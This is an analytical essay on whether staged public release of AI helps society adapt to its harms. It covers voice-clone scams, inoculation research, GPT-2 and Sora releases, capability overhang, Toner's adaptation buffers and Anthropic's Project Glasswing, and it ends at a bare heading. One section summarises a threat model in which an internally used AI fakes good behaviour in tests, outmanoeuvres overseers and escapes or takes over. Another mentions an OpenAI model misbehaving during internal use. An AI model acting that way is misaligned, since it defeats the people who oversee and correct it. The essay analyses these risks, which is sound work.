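# Does gradual public exposure to AI build resistance to its harms?

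## What it means for a society to build resistance to AI harms

Generative AI, software that produces text, speech, images and video, has reached the public in steps, each system somewhat stronger than the last. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its version of this practice iterative deployment. It releases a system, learns from how people use and misuse it, and then releases a stronger one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists giving society time to adapt among the reasons for this approach. Some critics reply that governments and firms can prepare while developers hold back the strongest capabilities. Others doubt that exposure teaches people much and suspect that it may make them less vigilant. Exposure here means any contact with an AI capability, whether a person uses it, sees its output or is harmed by it.

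### A phone call in Martinez

In *The Worst Day of My Life*, Del Mastro (2026) describes a call she received in Martinez, California, on the morning of 14 May 2026. A man said he had her daughter, and then she heard her daughter's voice, crying and apologising. The man spoke of a drug cartel and demanded $20,000. He kept Del Mastro on the line for five and a half hours and sent her from shop to shop, at first alone and then with her husband. The couple sent $4,200, and her husband sent another $1,200 after she heard the voice again and a second man made new threats. When the caller said her daughter was waiting outside a Walmart, nobody was there. Del Mastro then rang her daughter, who answered from work.

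Del Mastro gave this account as a witness at *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), a Senate Special Committee on Aging hearing on fraud against older Americans. She never mentions AI in the account, but Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, describes the voice as an AI clone. Arshad also reports that in tests by the security firm McAfee, three seconds of recorded speech were enough to produce a clone with an 85% match to the speaker.

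Of the several things that could have stopped the money from being sent, Del Mastro's own suspicion was probably the weakest. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people drop their defences when a voice resembles one they know. People who do become suspicious can also lose that suspicion. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong at the engineering firm Arup suspected a phishing attempt, then joined a video call where the chief financial officer and other colleagues looked and sounded right. They were all deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings or images that show people saying or doing things they did not), and he paid out about $25.6 million.

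A habit of checking who is calling depends less on being able to hear that a voice is fake. Del Mastro's call to her daughter ended the fraud against her, but she made it after the money had gone. Ferraro (2026), in *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, recounts a similar case from February 2020, the earliest he knows of, in which a Pennsylvania lawyer nearly wired $9,000 in bail money for his "son" and stopped only because his real son phoned by chance. In 2024, according to TechRadar's *'It 100% sounded just like her'*, a Ferrari executive deliberately tested a caller claiming to be the chief executive by asking him to name a book that the real one had just recommended, and the caller could not.

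Banks can catch scams that families miss. *Testimony of Paul Benda* (2026), given on behalf of the American Bankers Association, describes software that flags unusual payments before they go through and tellers who learn to notice when a customer is taking instructions over the phone. Del Mastro's caller ordered her to keep the line open and stay silent in the shops. She was also paying at money-transfer counters, and the cash could be collected in Mexico within ten minutes, which left almost no time to intervene.

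A society can also resist AI harms through law. Fraud is illegal with or without AI, and Ferraro notes that regulators rely on existing statutes because the United States had no national deepfake law as of July 2026, only a number of state ones. Since April 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited impersonating a business or a government body. The rule doesn't cover impersonating a private person, such as by cloning a daughter's voice, and the agency's plan to extend it to specific individuals was still a proposal. Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* describes a Senate bill, the AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026, that would create a federal framework for digital impersonation fraud.

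These defences all count as "societal adaptation", which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines as changes outside the AI system that reduce the harm done by a given capability at a given level of spread. A fall in voice-cloning fraud therefore counts as adaptation if good clones remain just as easy to get, but not if scammers have fewer clones because voice-cloning firms started demanding proof of the speaker's consent. Bernardi and colleagues also think that adaptation usually needs deliberate effort. They compare it with road safety in Britain, where speed limits and safety campaigns helped to protect pedestrians, as did pedestrians' own growing caution.

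### Four premises

OpenAI has put its case in terms of first-hand experience. A gradual transition, in the words of OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, lets people and institutions "personally experience the benefits and downsides" of AI systems while they adapt the economy and write regulation. OpenAI's *Our principles* adds that society needs to contend with each successive level of capability. As a claim about resistance to harm, this depends on four premises:

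1. Exposure causes learning. People and institutions that meet an AI capability end up better prepared than they would otherwise have been.
2. The learning is discernment, the ability to tell fake from real, and not mere distrust.
3. The learning lasts, and it carries over to stronger systems than the ones that taught it.
4. Nothing else supplies the learning as well: no warning, training course or rule that a bank adopts in advance.

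Any one of these can fail without the others failing. A listener might learn to accurately tell this year's cloned voices from real ones by their odd rhythm, but be unable to detect next year's. Benda describes a similar problem with written scams, where bad grammar and awkward phrasing used to be warning signs and AI now removes them. A family might also agree on a secret password, which Benda and Ferraro both recommend and which works against a cloned voice even if the family has never heard one.

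The failures also have different consequences. Gradual release does not protect people if they learn nothing, learn only distrust, or lose what they learned when the technology improves. If a leaflet about passwords teaches just as well, gradual release may still protect people, but that protection is no longer a good argument against delay, since a government could hold back a dangerous system and send out leaflets instead. Defenders of gradual release can fairly reply that people may ignore leaflets about dangers they have never encountered.

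### Where the vaccine comparison comes from

The idea that small doses of a danger build resistance to large ones comes from medicine, and psychology has had its own version since the 1960s. William McGuire, an American social psychologist, reasoned that a belief nobody has attacked is like a person raised in a germ-free environment, apparently healthy but without defences. *Sixty years later*, by Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, repeats his first experiment and summarises the result he and his colleague Papageorgis reported in 1961. People who first encountered weakened arguments against a view they held were less swayed by a later strong attack on it than people who had read only arguments in its favour, or no arguments.

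*Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* describes the two parts of McGuire's procedure. The first is threat, in which the person recognises that their position is vulnerable, usually because someone warns them that an attack is coming. The second is refutation in advance, in which the person sees examples of the hostile arguments together with answers to them. Psychological inoculation now means much the same thing applied to manipulation in general. Someone warns people of a trick and shows them a weakened, refuted example so that they resist the real one later. Researchers have applied the method to misinformation, and *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* cites a climate-change experiment in which it gave partial protection.

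Both parts seem to matter. According to *Vaccination against misinformation*, a sense of threat is necessary but does not produce effective resistance by itself. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* treats threat as a threshold, where enough triggers the defensive response and more adds little. On that view, five hours of terror would protect people no better than a calm warning. Two findings give more support to the idea of learning by exposure. First, meeting a hostile message can create some sense of threat without any warning, although *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* reports that an explicit warning tends to work better. Second, *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* describes refutations as equally effective whether or not they address the same arguments that people meet later. This is encouraging for the third premise, but it concerns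 new arguments and is little evidence of protection against better forgeries.

Ordinary contact with AI lacks most of this. A vaccine contains a virus too weak to make the patient ill, whereas the voice on Del Mastro's telephone was convincing enough to cost her family $5,400. Early AI systems are less capable than later ones, but people are still exposed to scams as strong as scammers can make them with each system. They also get no refutation, since no one comes on the line after a fraudulent call to explain how the trick worked.

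Many people never find out that they were deceived. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, respondents said that 12% of the scams they described from 2025 involved AI or a deepfake, but Gallup cautions that victims may find AI hard to detect. In a small experiment, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people listened to 16 recordings of scam scripts, some in human voices and some in synthetic ones. They did little better than chance at telling the voices apart but reported moderate to high confidence, which would give them no reason to change how they listen.

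McGuire's procedure also fits this case poorly because he wanted to help people keep a belief they already held, whereas a mother who answers the phone has no existing belief about the call to defend. She has to judge something new, quickly, while frightened. Arshad's article about Del Mastro is closer to McGuire's procedure than the call was, because it warns readers, shows them the trick and explains how a code word defeats it. Readers can learn this without hearing a cloned voice, although the article exists only because somebody was harmed.

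### Using AI, seeing its output, being harmed by it

"Exposure" covers experiences that may teach different things. Using AI is the most deliberate kind. Someone who drafts letters with a chatbot learns what it does well and where it makes things up, but there is no obvious reason this should help them recognize a synthetic voice. In a 2026 study of 4,100 American adults by Fred Heiding and colleagues, reported by TechRadar, people who regularly used AI were no better at identifying synthetic voices than people with no exposure to it. Growth in chatbot use is therefore poor evidence that a population can resist deception by cloned voices.

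Nearly everyone sees AI output, often without noticing it. They usually don't get corrective feedback, which means being told after a judgment whether it was right. A person who scrolls past a hundred generated pictures and takes them all for photographs has not learned to recognize them, despite the exposure. Gallup found that 41% of American adults encounter an attempted scam at least once a day, but the figure covers scams of every sort, not only those that use AI, and includes only attempts that respondents themselves suspected.

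Harm often brings feedback, as it did for Del Mastro, who knew she had been deceived the moment her daughter answered. But harm is also the rarest kind of exposure. According to Gallup, 6% of American adults lost money to a scam in 2025. If AI played a part in 12% of those cases, it affected about seven adults in a thousand, plus however many never realised. Since few people directly experience the exposure that teaches most clearly, anyone arguing for gradual release has to explain how the lesson reaches everyone else. The likely routes are family conversations, news reports, bank training and legislation.

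### Discernment and blanket suspicion

Suppose that people do change after exposure, and start to catch more fakes. They might have become better judges, or they might simply have begun to doubt everything. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to test them on real items as well as fake ones. A fake that the listener calls fake is a hit. A real item that the listener calls fake is a false alarm. Take 100 calls from relatives, of which 50 are genuine and 50 cloned (the numbers are invented):

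| Listener | Hits, out of 50 cloned calls | False alarms, out of 50 real calls | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 25 | 10 | 30 points |
| After exposure, more discerning | 40 | 10 | 60 points |
| After exposure, more suspicious | 40 | 25 | 30 points |
| Believes no call at all | 50 | 50 | 0 points |

The discerning listener and the suspicious listener both catch 40 clones, so they would score equally in a study that played only clones. But the suspicious listener is no better than before at telling real from fake, as the last column shows, and still gets 65 out of 100 answers right. The difference between the two listeners grows outside the laboratory, because most calls from relatives are real. With 99 genuine calls for each cloned one, the suspicious listener would doubt about 50 genuine calls and the discerning listener about 20.

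The harm from those false alarms depends on what people do next. If a doubtful mother hangs up and rings her daughter on the usual number, she loses a minute, but if she ignores a real emergency, the consequences may be serious. This is why the bankers' advice does not rely on customers recognising a fake voice. Benda wants customers to change how they decide, so that a convincing voice can never trigger a payment by itself. A family that checks every urgent request for money hardly needs to judge whether the call is genuine, because they can find out by checking. Suspicion is more worrying when people have no easy way to check, and Ferraro warns that this sort of scepticism can turn into cynicism.

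### The internal–public gap

Public exposure is limited to AI that people can use, but developers also use systems that nobody outside the company can. The internal–public gap is the difference between the strongest AI a developer uses itself and the strongest AI the public can use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such internal system, a model built for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI presents the episode as support for iterative deployment, but the experience came from use inside the company, and the public had no chance to practise on the model.

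When the gap between frontier AI systems and widely available ones is small, people get used to something close to what is coming next. When it is wide, they practise on weak systems and may then suddenly meet a much stronger one because the developer releases it, a rival catches up or somebody steals it. But Bernardi and colleagues point out that defenders could use frontier systems while widely available ones lag behind, for instance to find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them. If developers had kept voice cloning to themselves for five years and then released it at today's quality, no family would have heard a clumsy early clone or known a neighbour who lost money to one. Banks and money-transfer firms, however, would have had five years to slow down urgent cash payments, provided that someone had warned them and they had believed the warning.

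## The case for releasing AI capabilities step by step

People who favour gradual release doubt that banks would act on a warning about a voice cloner nobody outside its developer had heard. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in October 2025 that people ignore the company's technology when its staff talk about it and take notice only once they release it, according to Field (2025), in *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*. His usual example is ChatGPT. In a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he recalled that people used to meet talk of AGI with disbelief or indifference, and started to care when they could use the chatbot. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans.)

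*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in 2023, adds two reasons for learning by use. The first is that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so a company that plans without seeing how AI is used will probably plan for the wrong problems. The second is that mistakes do less harm early on. OpenAI wanted to deploy weaker versions first, so that people could work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low" and nobody would have only "one shot to get it right". On this view, society will face powerful AI anyway and cannot foresee its mistakes, so it should make them while AI is still weak.

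The ChatGPT story is good evidence that a release gets attention, but much weaker evidence that attention leads to defences. Altman gave no measurement of that effect.

### GPT-2, released in four sizes

OpenAI first tried staged release, which means releasing a weaker version of a system, or releasing it to few people, before releasing it in full, in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before it stopped making sense. In February the company withheld the full model for fear of misuse and published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, a rough measure of its size). It followed with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the company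 left gaps between releases to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. A Stanford-led survey, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), describes a broader hope that the delay would also give society time to adapt.

Researchers learned more about GPT-2's risks during the nine months. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. By November, Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions, and OpenAI reported scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small increase between the last two versions made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.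 OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had said in August that a usable detector might need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

Most of this came from researchers running tests, and OpenAI had given its research partners the full-size model while the public still had smaller ones. Public release added the chance to watch for misuse. None of OpenAI's published findings concerned whether ordinary readers had become harder to fool. The GPT-2 release is therefore evidence that staging can help a developer learn about its model, but it offers little evidence on whether the public learned anything.

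OpenAI also had limited control over the timetable. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes an independent researcher who announced that he had replicated the model and meant to publish it. In 2022, Stability AI first offered the image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights (the model itself, which anyone can then run) later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

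### The argument over what GPT-2 showed

In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI linked iterative deployment to a change in how it expects AI to develop. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, when systems would jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to practice safety was to treat current systems with far more caution than they seemed to warrant, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, each of which can teach developers how to make the next one safe.

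Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI and took part in the GPT-2 decisions, objected publicly. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him calling the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI put the model out in increments and shared lessons at each one. He said none of it depended on expecting a sudden jump to AGI. He was more worried about the burden of proof he thought the statement set up, under which a company keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

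Brundage is mostly right about the history. In November 2019, OpenAI described the GPT-2 release as a test case for developers of future powerful models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was left over from a different philosophy. But according to CSET, OpenAI announced the staged release only in May, so people watching in February saw a company refusing to publish its model, with no schedule for releasing it. OpenAI's 2025 statement that it "initially didn't release the model" is accurate for February but omits the rest of the year.

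The dispute over GPT-2 affects whether a developer can hold a model back for months to study it and still be releasing gradually. It can if GPT-2's release was an example of iterative deployment. But if that release was a mistake based on an outdated theory, holding a model back starts to look like the opposite of iterative deployment.

The size of the steps is also a problem. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another. But if the changes are minor, it's unclear why they need a gradual rollout. A model barely stronger than those already on sale gives people almost nothing new to adapt to, and a developer that tested it well and could block misuse would gain little from releasing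 it cautiously. A staged rollout would matter more when a modest improvement makes catastrophic misuse possible, but that is also when letting the public practise is most dangerous. A defender can answer that the jumps are small because developers release often, and would grow if they stopped. I think this justifies gradual release as a general policy, but it does less to justify an elaborate staged rollout for each new model.

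OpenAI has also kept the option to change or limit gradual release. In 2023 it wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment, such as empowering malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. In its 2025 statement, it listed milder options for risky models: limiting them to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI has developed while keeping the AI itself private. It also conceded that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, which weakens the premise that what people learn from one system carries over to the next.

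### Sora as a rehearsal

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, on 30 September 2025, along with an app for sharing the videos. Altman told a16z that it was important to give society "a taste of what's coming", because video models that can deepfake anyone would soon be everywhere and video affects people more strongly than text. He said society and technology have to evolve together, and added, "You can’t just drop the thing at the end." Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, made the same case in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. He wanted to avoid "dropping bombshells on the world" and wanted people to start working out rules before digital copies of themselves are running errands for them.

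Altman made his strongest claim to the reporters. He said OpenAI would soon lose its lead in video and others would flood the world with clips made without its safeguards, so it should use the time before then to make people understand that video had changed. Field reported him saying that the "only way that we know of" to help mitigate the problem was to "get the world to experience it". This is literally wrong, because families can use a password without having experienced fake video, and OpenAI itself was using other mitigations, including watermarks and a rule that people must consent before others use their likeness. It is more plausible that nothing else gets a whole society to pay attention.

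OpenAI learned things from the launch that it had failed to predict. It had required copyright holders to opt out if they didn't want their characters in Sora videos, and it reversed that policy within days of the outcry. Altman had expected people to make their likenesses either public or private, but found that many would share them only with limits on what the copy could say. This is the quick feedback that *Planning for AGI and beyond* promised. But other people were also learning how to bypass Sora's safeguards. Tutorials on removing its watermark spread online within the first week or so, and some users reportedly got around the likeness rules to threaten or sexualise people.

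The app lasted just under seven months. OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026, and the app has been unavailable since 26 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* gives 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cited growing demand for computing power and said the team would work on simulating the world for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) also cites competition from Anthropic and Google, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) describes Sora as one of the unprofitable products likely to be dropped before a possible stock market listing.

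Critics had suspected commercial motives. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime industry critic, told Nolan that OpenAI's 2025 safety statement felt like marketing. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, called the company's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) describes the app as a bid for the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that goes to TikTok and its rivals. Altman had said that profit on Sora was not among his top ten concerns, but that OpenAI would have to be very profitable someday.

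The argument may be correct even if OpenAI profits from it, and people with no video app to sell make versions of it. But a release schedule based on business needs will match society's need for practice only by luck. If society needed Sora to practise on in October, it presumably still needed practice in March, when OpenAI decided that its computing power was worth more elsewhere. Perhaps seven months were enough, or rival video models could serve the same purpose, but the spokesperson mentioned neither possibility.

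### Overhang

Paul Christiano makes a version of this argument in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). Until early 2021, he worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Critics said that RLHF had hastened dangerous systems by making AI more useful. Christiano replies, among other things, that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, a stock of unused capability that people could later exploit quickly. He expected that people would have underestimated AI for longer, with slower progress at first and then "faster and more abrupt change later" when they realised their mistake.

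Christiano put rough numbers on the idea later that year in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which deals with agents, systems that carry out a task by calling a language model many times. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, because somebody would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now, since safety researchers would have more realistic systems to study. On these guesses, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now. He thought the later slowdown could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9 of a day. At 0.9, society comes out 0.8 of a day ahead, and at 0 it loses the day. He notes that the effect can't hold for every kind of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI exactly a day closer.

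Christiano was writing about research and investment, and only part of his argument applies to public release. A company that keeps a model private while training its successor leaves few easy improvements unmade, but other people become increasingly unaware of how capable AI is. Christiano thought that better understanding of AI capabilities could cut the risk by tens of percent, but he proposed to spread that understanding by publishing tests and their results, which doesn't require releasing the model. Whether publishing results would be enough depends on how far Altman is right that people ignore what they cannot try.

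ChatGPT shocked the public even though a series of models had come out before it, because most of them had never reached the public in a form that was easy to use. In the comments under his RLHF essay, Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact to a large mismatch between what people believed about language models and what the models could do. Developers had been able to use its predecessor GPT-3, yet few people had appreciated even that model. A commenter replied that the launch had set Google and Microsoft racing and would bring AGI perhaps 8 to 16 weeks sooner. Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks. By either estimate, a release that alerts people to what AI can do also leaves them less time to respond.

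### The models that stay inside

By mid-2026 the overhang had become real. Anthropic had used its model Claude Mythos internally since 24 February without releasing it to the public, and the American government had restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Around the end of June, a blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *Beware delaying public deployment*. Its author fears a wide gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI available to the public, mainly because of two possible catastrophes: an AI seizing power to pursue goals no human has, and a small group using AI to seize power for itself.

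The argument starts with a company that uses an AI internally to do AI research while the public has no access to it. That AI helps to build a stronger one, which the company releases. The stronger AI takes over if it is both able and inclined to, and otherwise goes to work on the next model. The AI that did the research has shaped its successor's goals. By the time a model capable of taking over is ready for release, it may be able to fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to stop it or escape from the company. The company will also be under pressure from competitors to release it. On this argument, the time to intervene is when the company first hands its research to an AI, rather than through safety checks at release.

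Delaying only a model's release does not delay that earlier moment and, on this account, makes it more dangerous. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI progress explode, while the public uses models that are months behind, which contributes to the failure to act. Public release would show more people what AI can do, spread power more widely and give outside safety researchers access to the best models. For models close to automating AI research, the author would have companies release them to the public before using them for their own research, reversing the usual order.

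Limited access might be a safer way to get some of these benefits, and it can work well for finding faults in a model. Limited internal use was enough to expose the failures of the long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place, the misbehaviour that still got through was of low severity. The AI Futures author wants release to bring broad awareness and a fuller picture of what the models can do, and guesses that giving access to selected partners, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, misses most of that. This guess concerns political awareness more than anyone's ability to resist a cloned voice.

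The author advises against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too. This advice conflicts with some well-known safety laws. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a risk report before they release a frontier model to the public, and the author worries that such rules widen the gap. The author is tentative about this, and accepts that delaying release might be a useful first step towards delaying development.

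It also makes two large concessions. The first is that public models help competitors, who can use them for their own AI research or train on their outputs. The author considers this plausibly the biggest downside of release. The second is that holding back the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, would probably make the world safer in the short term, though the effect over one to five years is unclear. The best strategy against misuse might even be to deliberately keep public models far behind the best ones, so that defenders always have better AI than attackers. But developers would need discipline to maintain this and would give up a great deal of income, and if public models ever did jump forward, people might be less prepared than if they had met each improvement as it came.

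## The case for holding capabilities back while defences are built

People who favour holding capabilities back accept that a delay does little good unless defenders use it. They argue that if a developer first shows a new capability to software companies, banks, governments and others who can act on it, they can build defences before criminals get the same tools. The public is then safer without having had to learn from being harmed.

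### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues set out what such preparation would involve. They divide the route from an AI system to damage into five steps. Someone develops a capability, which then diffuses to various users. Someone uses it in a way that could do harm. That use causes a first harmful event, the "initial harm", which leads to a wider impact on lives, money or national security.

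Developers and regulators can act before the first two steps, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by limiting who gets it. Adaptation covers the other three steps. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy limits the damage when one does.

The 2024 paper illustrates this with spear phishing, fraudulent email tailored to its recipient. In its example, a criminal uses AI to write such emails, breaks into an arms manufacturer's systems and sells what he finds to a foreign state. Bernardi's later post, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describes a hypothetical AI system that can largely automate phishing for financial scams.

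| | Phishing for a company's secrets | Phishing for people's money |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make staff names and contact details harder to find | Pass laws and visibly enforce them; get better at detecting misuse |
| Defend | Train staff; flag suspicious emails; let very few people open sensitive files, and only with colleagues' approval | Improve spam filters; raise public awareness |
| Remedy | Keep false documents on the servers alongside real ones; make it less attractive for staff with know-how to work for the foreign state | Insure or compensate victims |

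Most of these measures need only a few organisations to act. An email provider can improve its spam filter without its customers learning anything. But staff training and public awareness work only if many people change what they do.

To put such measures in place, society has to repeatedly identify and assess risks and possible responses, implement some of those responses, and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience. Some of the information it needs is available before release, when developers and outside testers can check a model for dangerous capabilities. Usage statistics and incident reports are available only once people are using the system, so holding a model back means going without that evidence. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, to give society more time to adapt. They differ from OpenAI mainly in how much deliberate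 work they think must go with it.

Their historical examples give only limited support to preparing in advance. British road deaths rose with the number of vehicles and began to fall only around 1970, after decades of casualties, though complaints about car safety had peaked in 1965, according to Bernardi's post. Smoking also took decades to reduce after people widely understood its dangers. The authors blame such delays on a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor international coordination. Their example of preparing before the harm is more modest. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread.

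### Adaptation buffers

The faster an AI capability spreads, the less time people have to prepare for it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposed treating this time as an "adaptation buffer". She was arguing against a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from malicious users indefinitely.

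The buffer exists because training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so at first only a few companies can build one, while the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly as chips and training methods improve. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

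This matters because a terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack. Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks an indefinite ban on dangerous AI would become just as intrusive and ineffective.

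An interview with Helen Toner on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* describes the buffer as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and the point when it is widely accessible. In her essay, Toner lets it start earlier, once people can clearly forecast the capability. Society can therefore lengthen the buffer at either end. Better forecasts start it earlier, and Toner welcomes "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with tasks such as making bioweapons. Developers can delay its end by keeping new models private while openly available ones lag by months or years. Leaks and thefts shorten the buffer, and so would a new technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

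Toner suggests ambitious ways to use the time, none of which requires the public to have tried the AI. She says she is no expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Governments could prepare for cyberattacks by teaching infrastructure operators about the coming threats, helping them rework their security, encouraging companies to build defensive tools on the best models, and planning for recovery from major attacks. They could prepare for engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and funding vaccines that work against many pathogens.

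She also limits her claim. If AI advances so fast that several such threats arrive within a few years, she does not "particularly like our chances". She does not expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control, because society has long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but no experience with machines more capable than humans.

### Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic carried out something close to Toner's plan for one capability. In February, the month it began using Claude Mythos internally, it set an early version to search for flaws that an attacker could exploit in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain (Anthropic, 2026). On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to defenders and not to the public (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The launch partners included Apple, Google,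 Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It warned that similar capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely.

Mythos found flaws quickly. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

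Open-source projects had much more trouble keeping up. Coopersmith (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the current Anthropic dashboard (2026) gives the figures for November. Both sets of figures cover vulnerabilities of every severity found by Mythos and other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
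| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixes Anthropic knew of | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known fix rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to check and repair them. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the candidate flaws by November. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, because each serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Even after a fix is published, users aren't protected until they install it.

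Critics think even these numbers overstate the project's results. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The dashboard's figure of 629 includes every fix Anthropic knows of, even those that maintainers released without an advisory. Garrity also questions how Anthropic can report that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real when the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. Part of the explanation is that the 94.2% describes findings that outside firms had checked, while Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without that check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains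 that the percentage also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix.

Garrity could trace 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of two that attackers had exploited. He reads this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number exploited would also be low if defenders had fixed the important flaws in time, so it doesn't show whether Glasswing prevented attacks.

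Anthropic's own figures complicate the case for restricted access, because a public model has helped defenders too. In May it reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, which is publicly available, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is more than three times the number of open-source fixes it could count in November. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process. If so, keeping Mythos private for longer would do little for open-source projects unless more people were available to make repairs.

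### Trusted access at OpenAI

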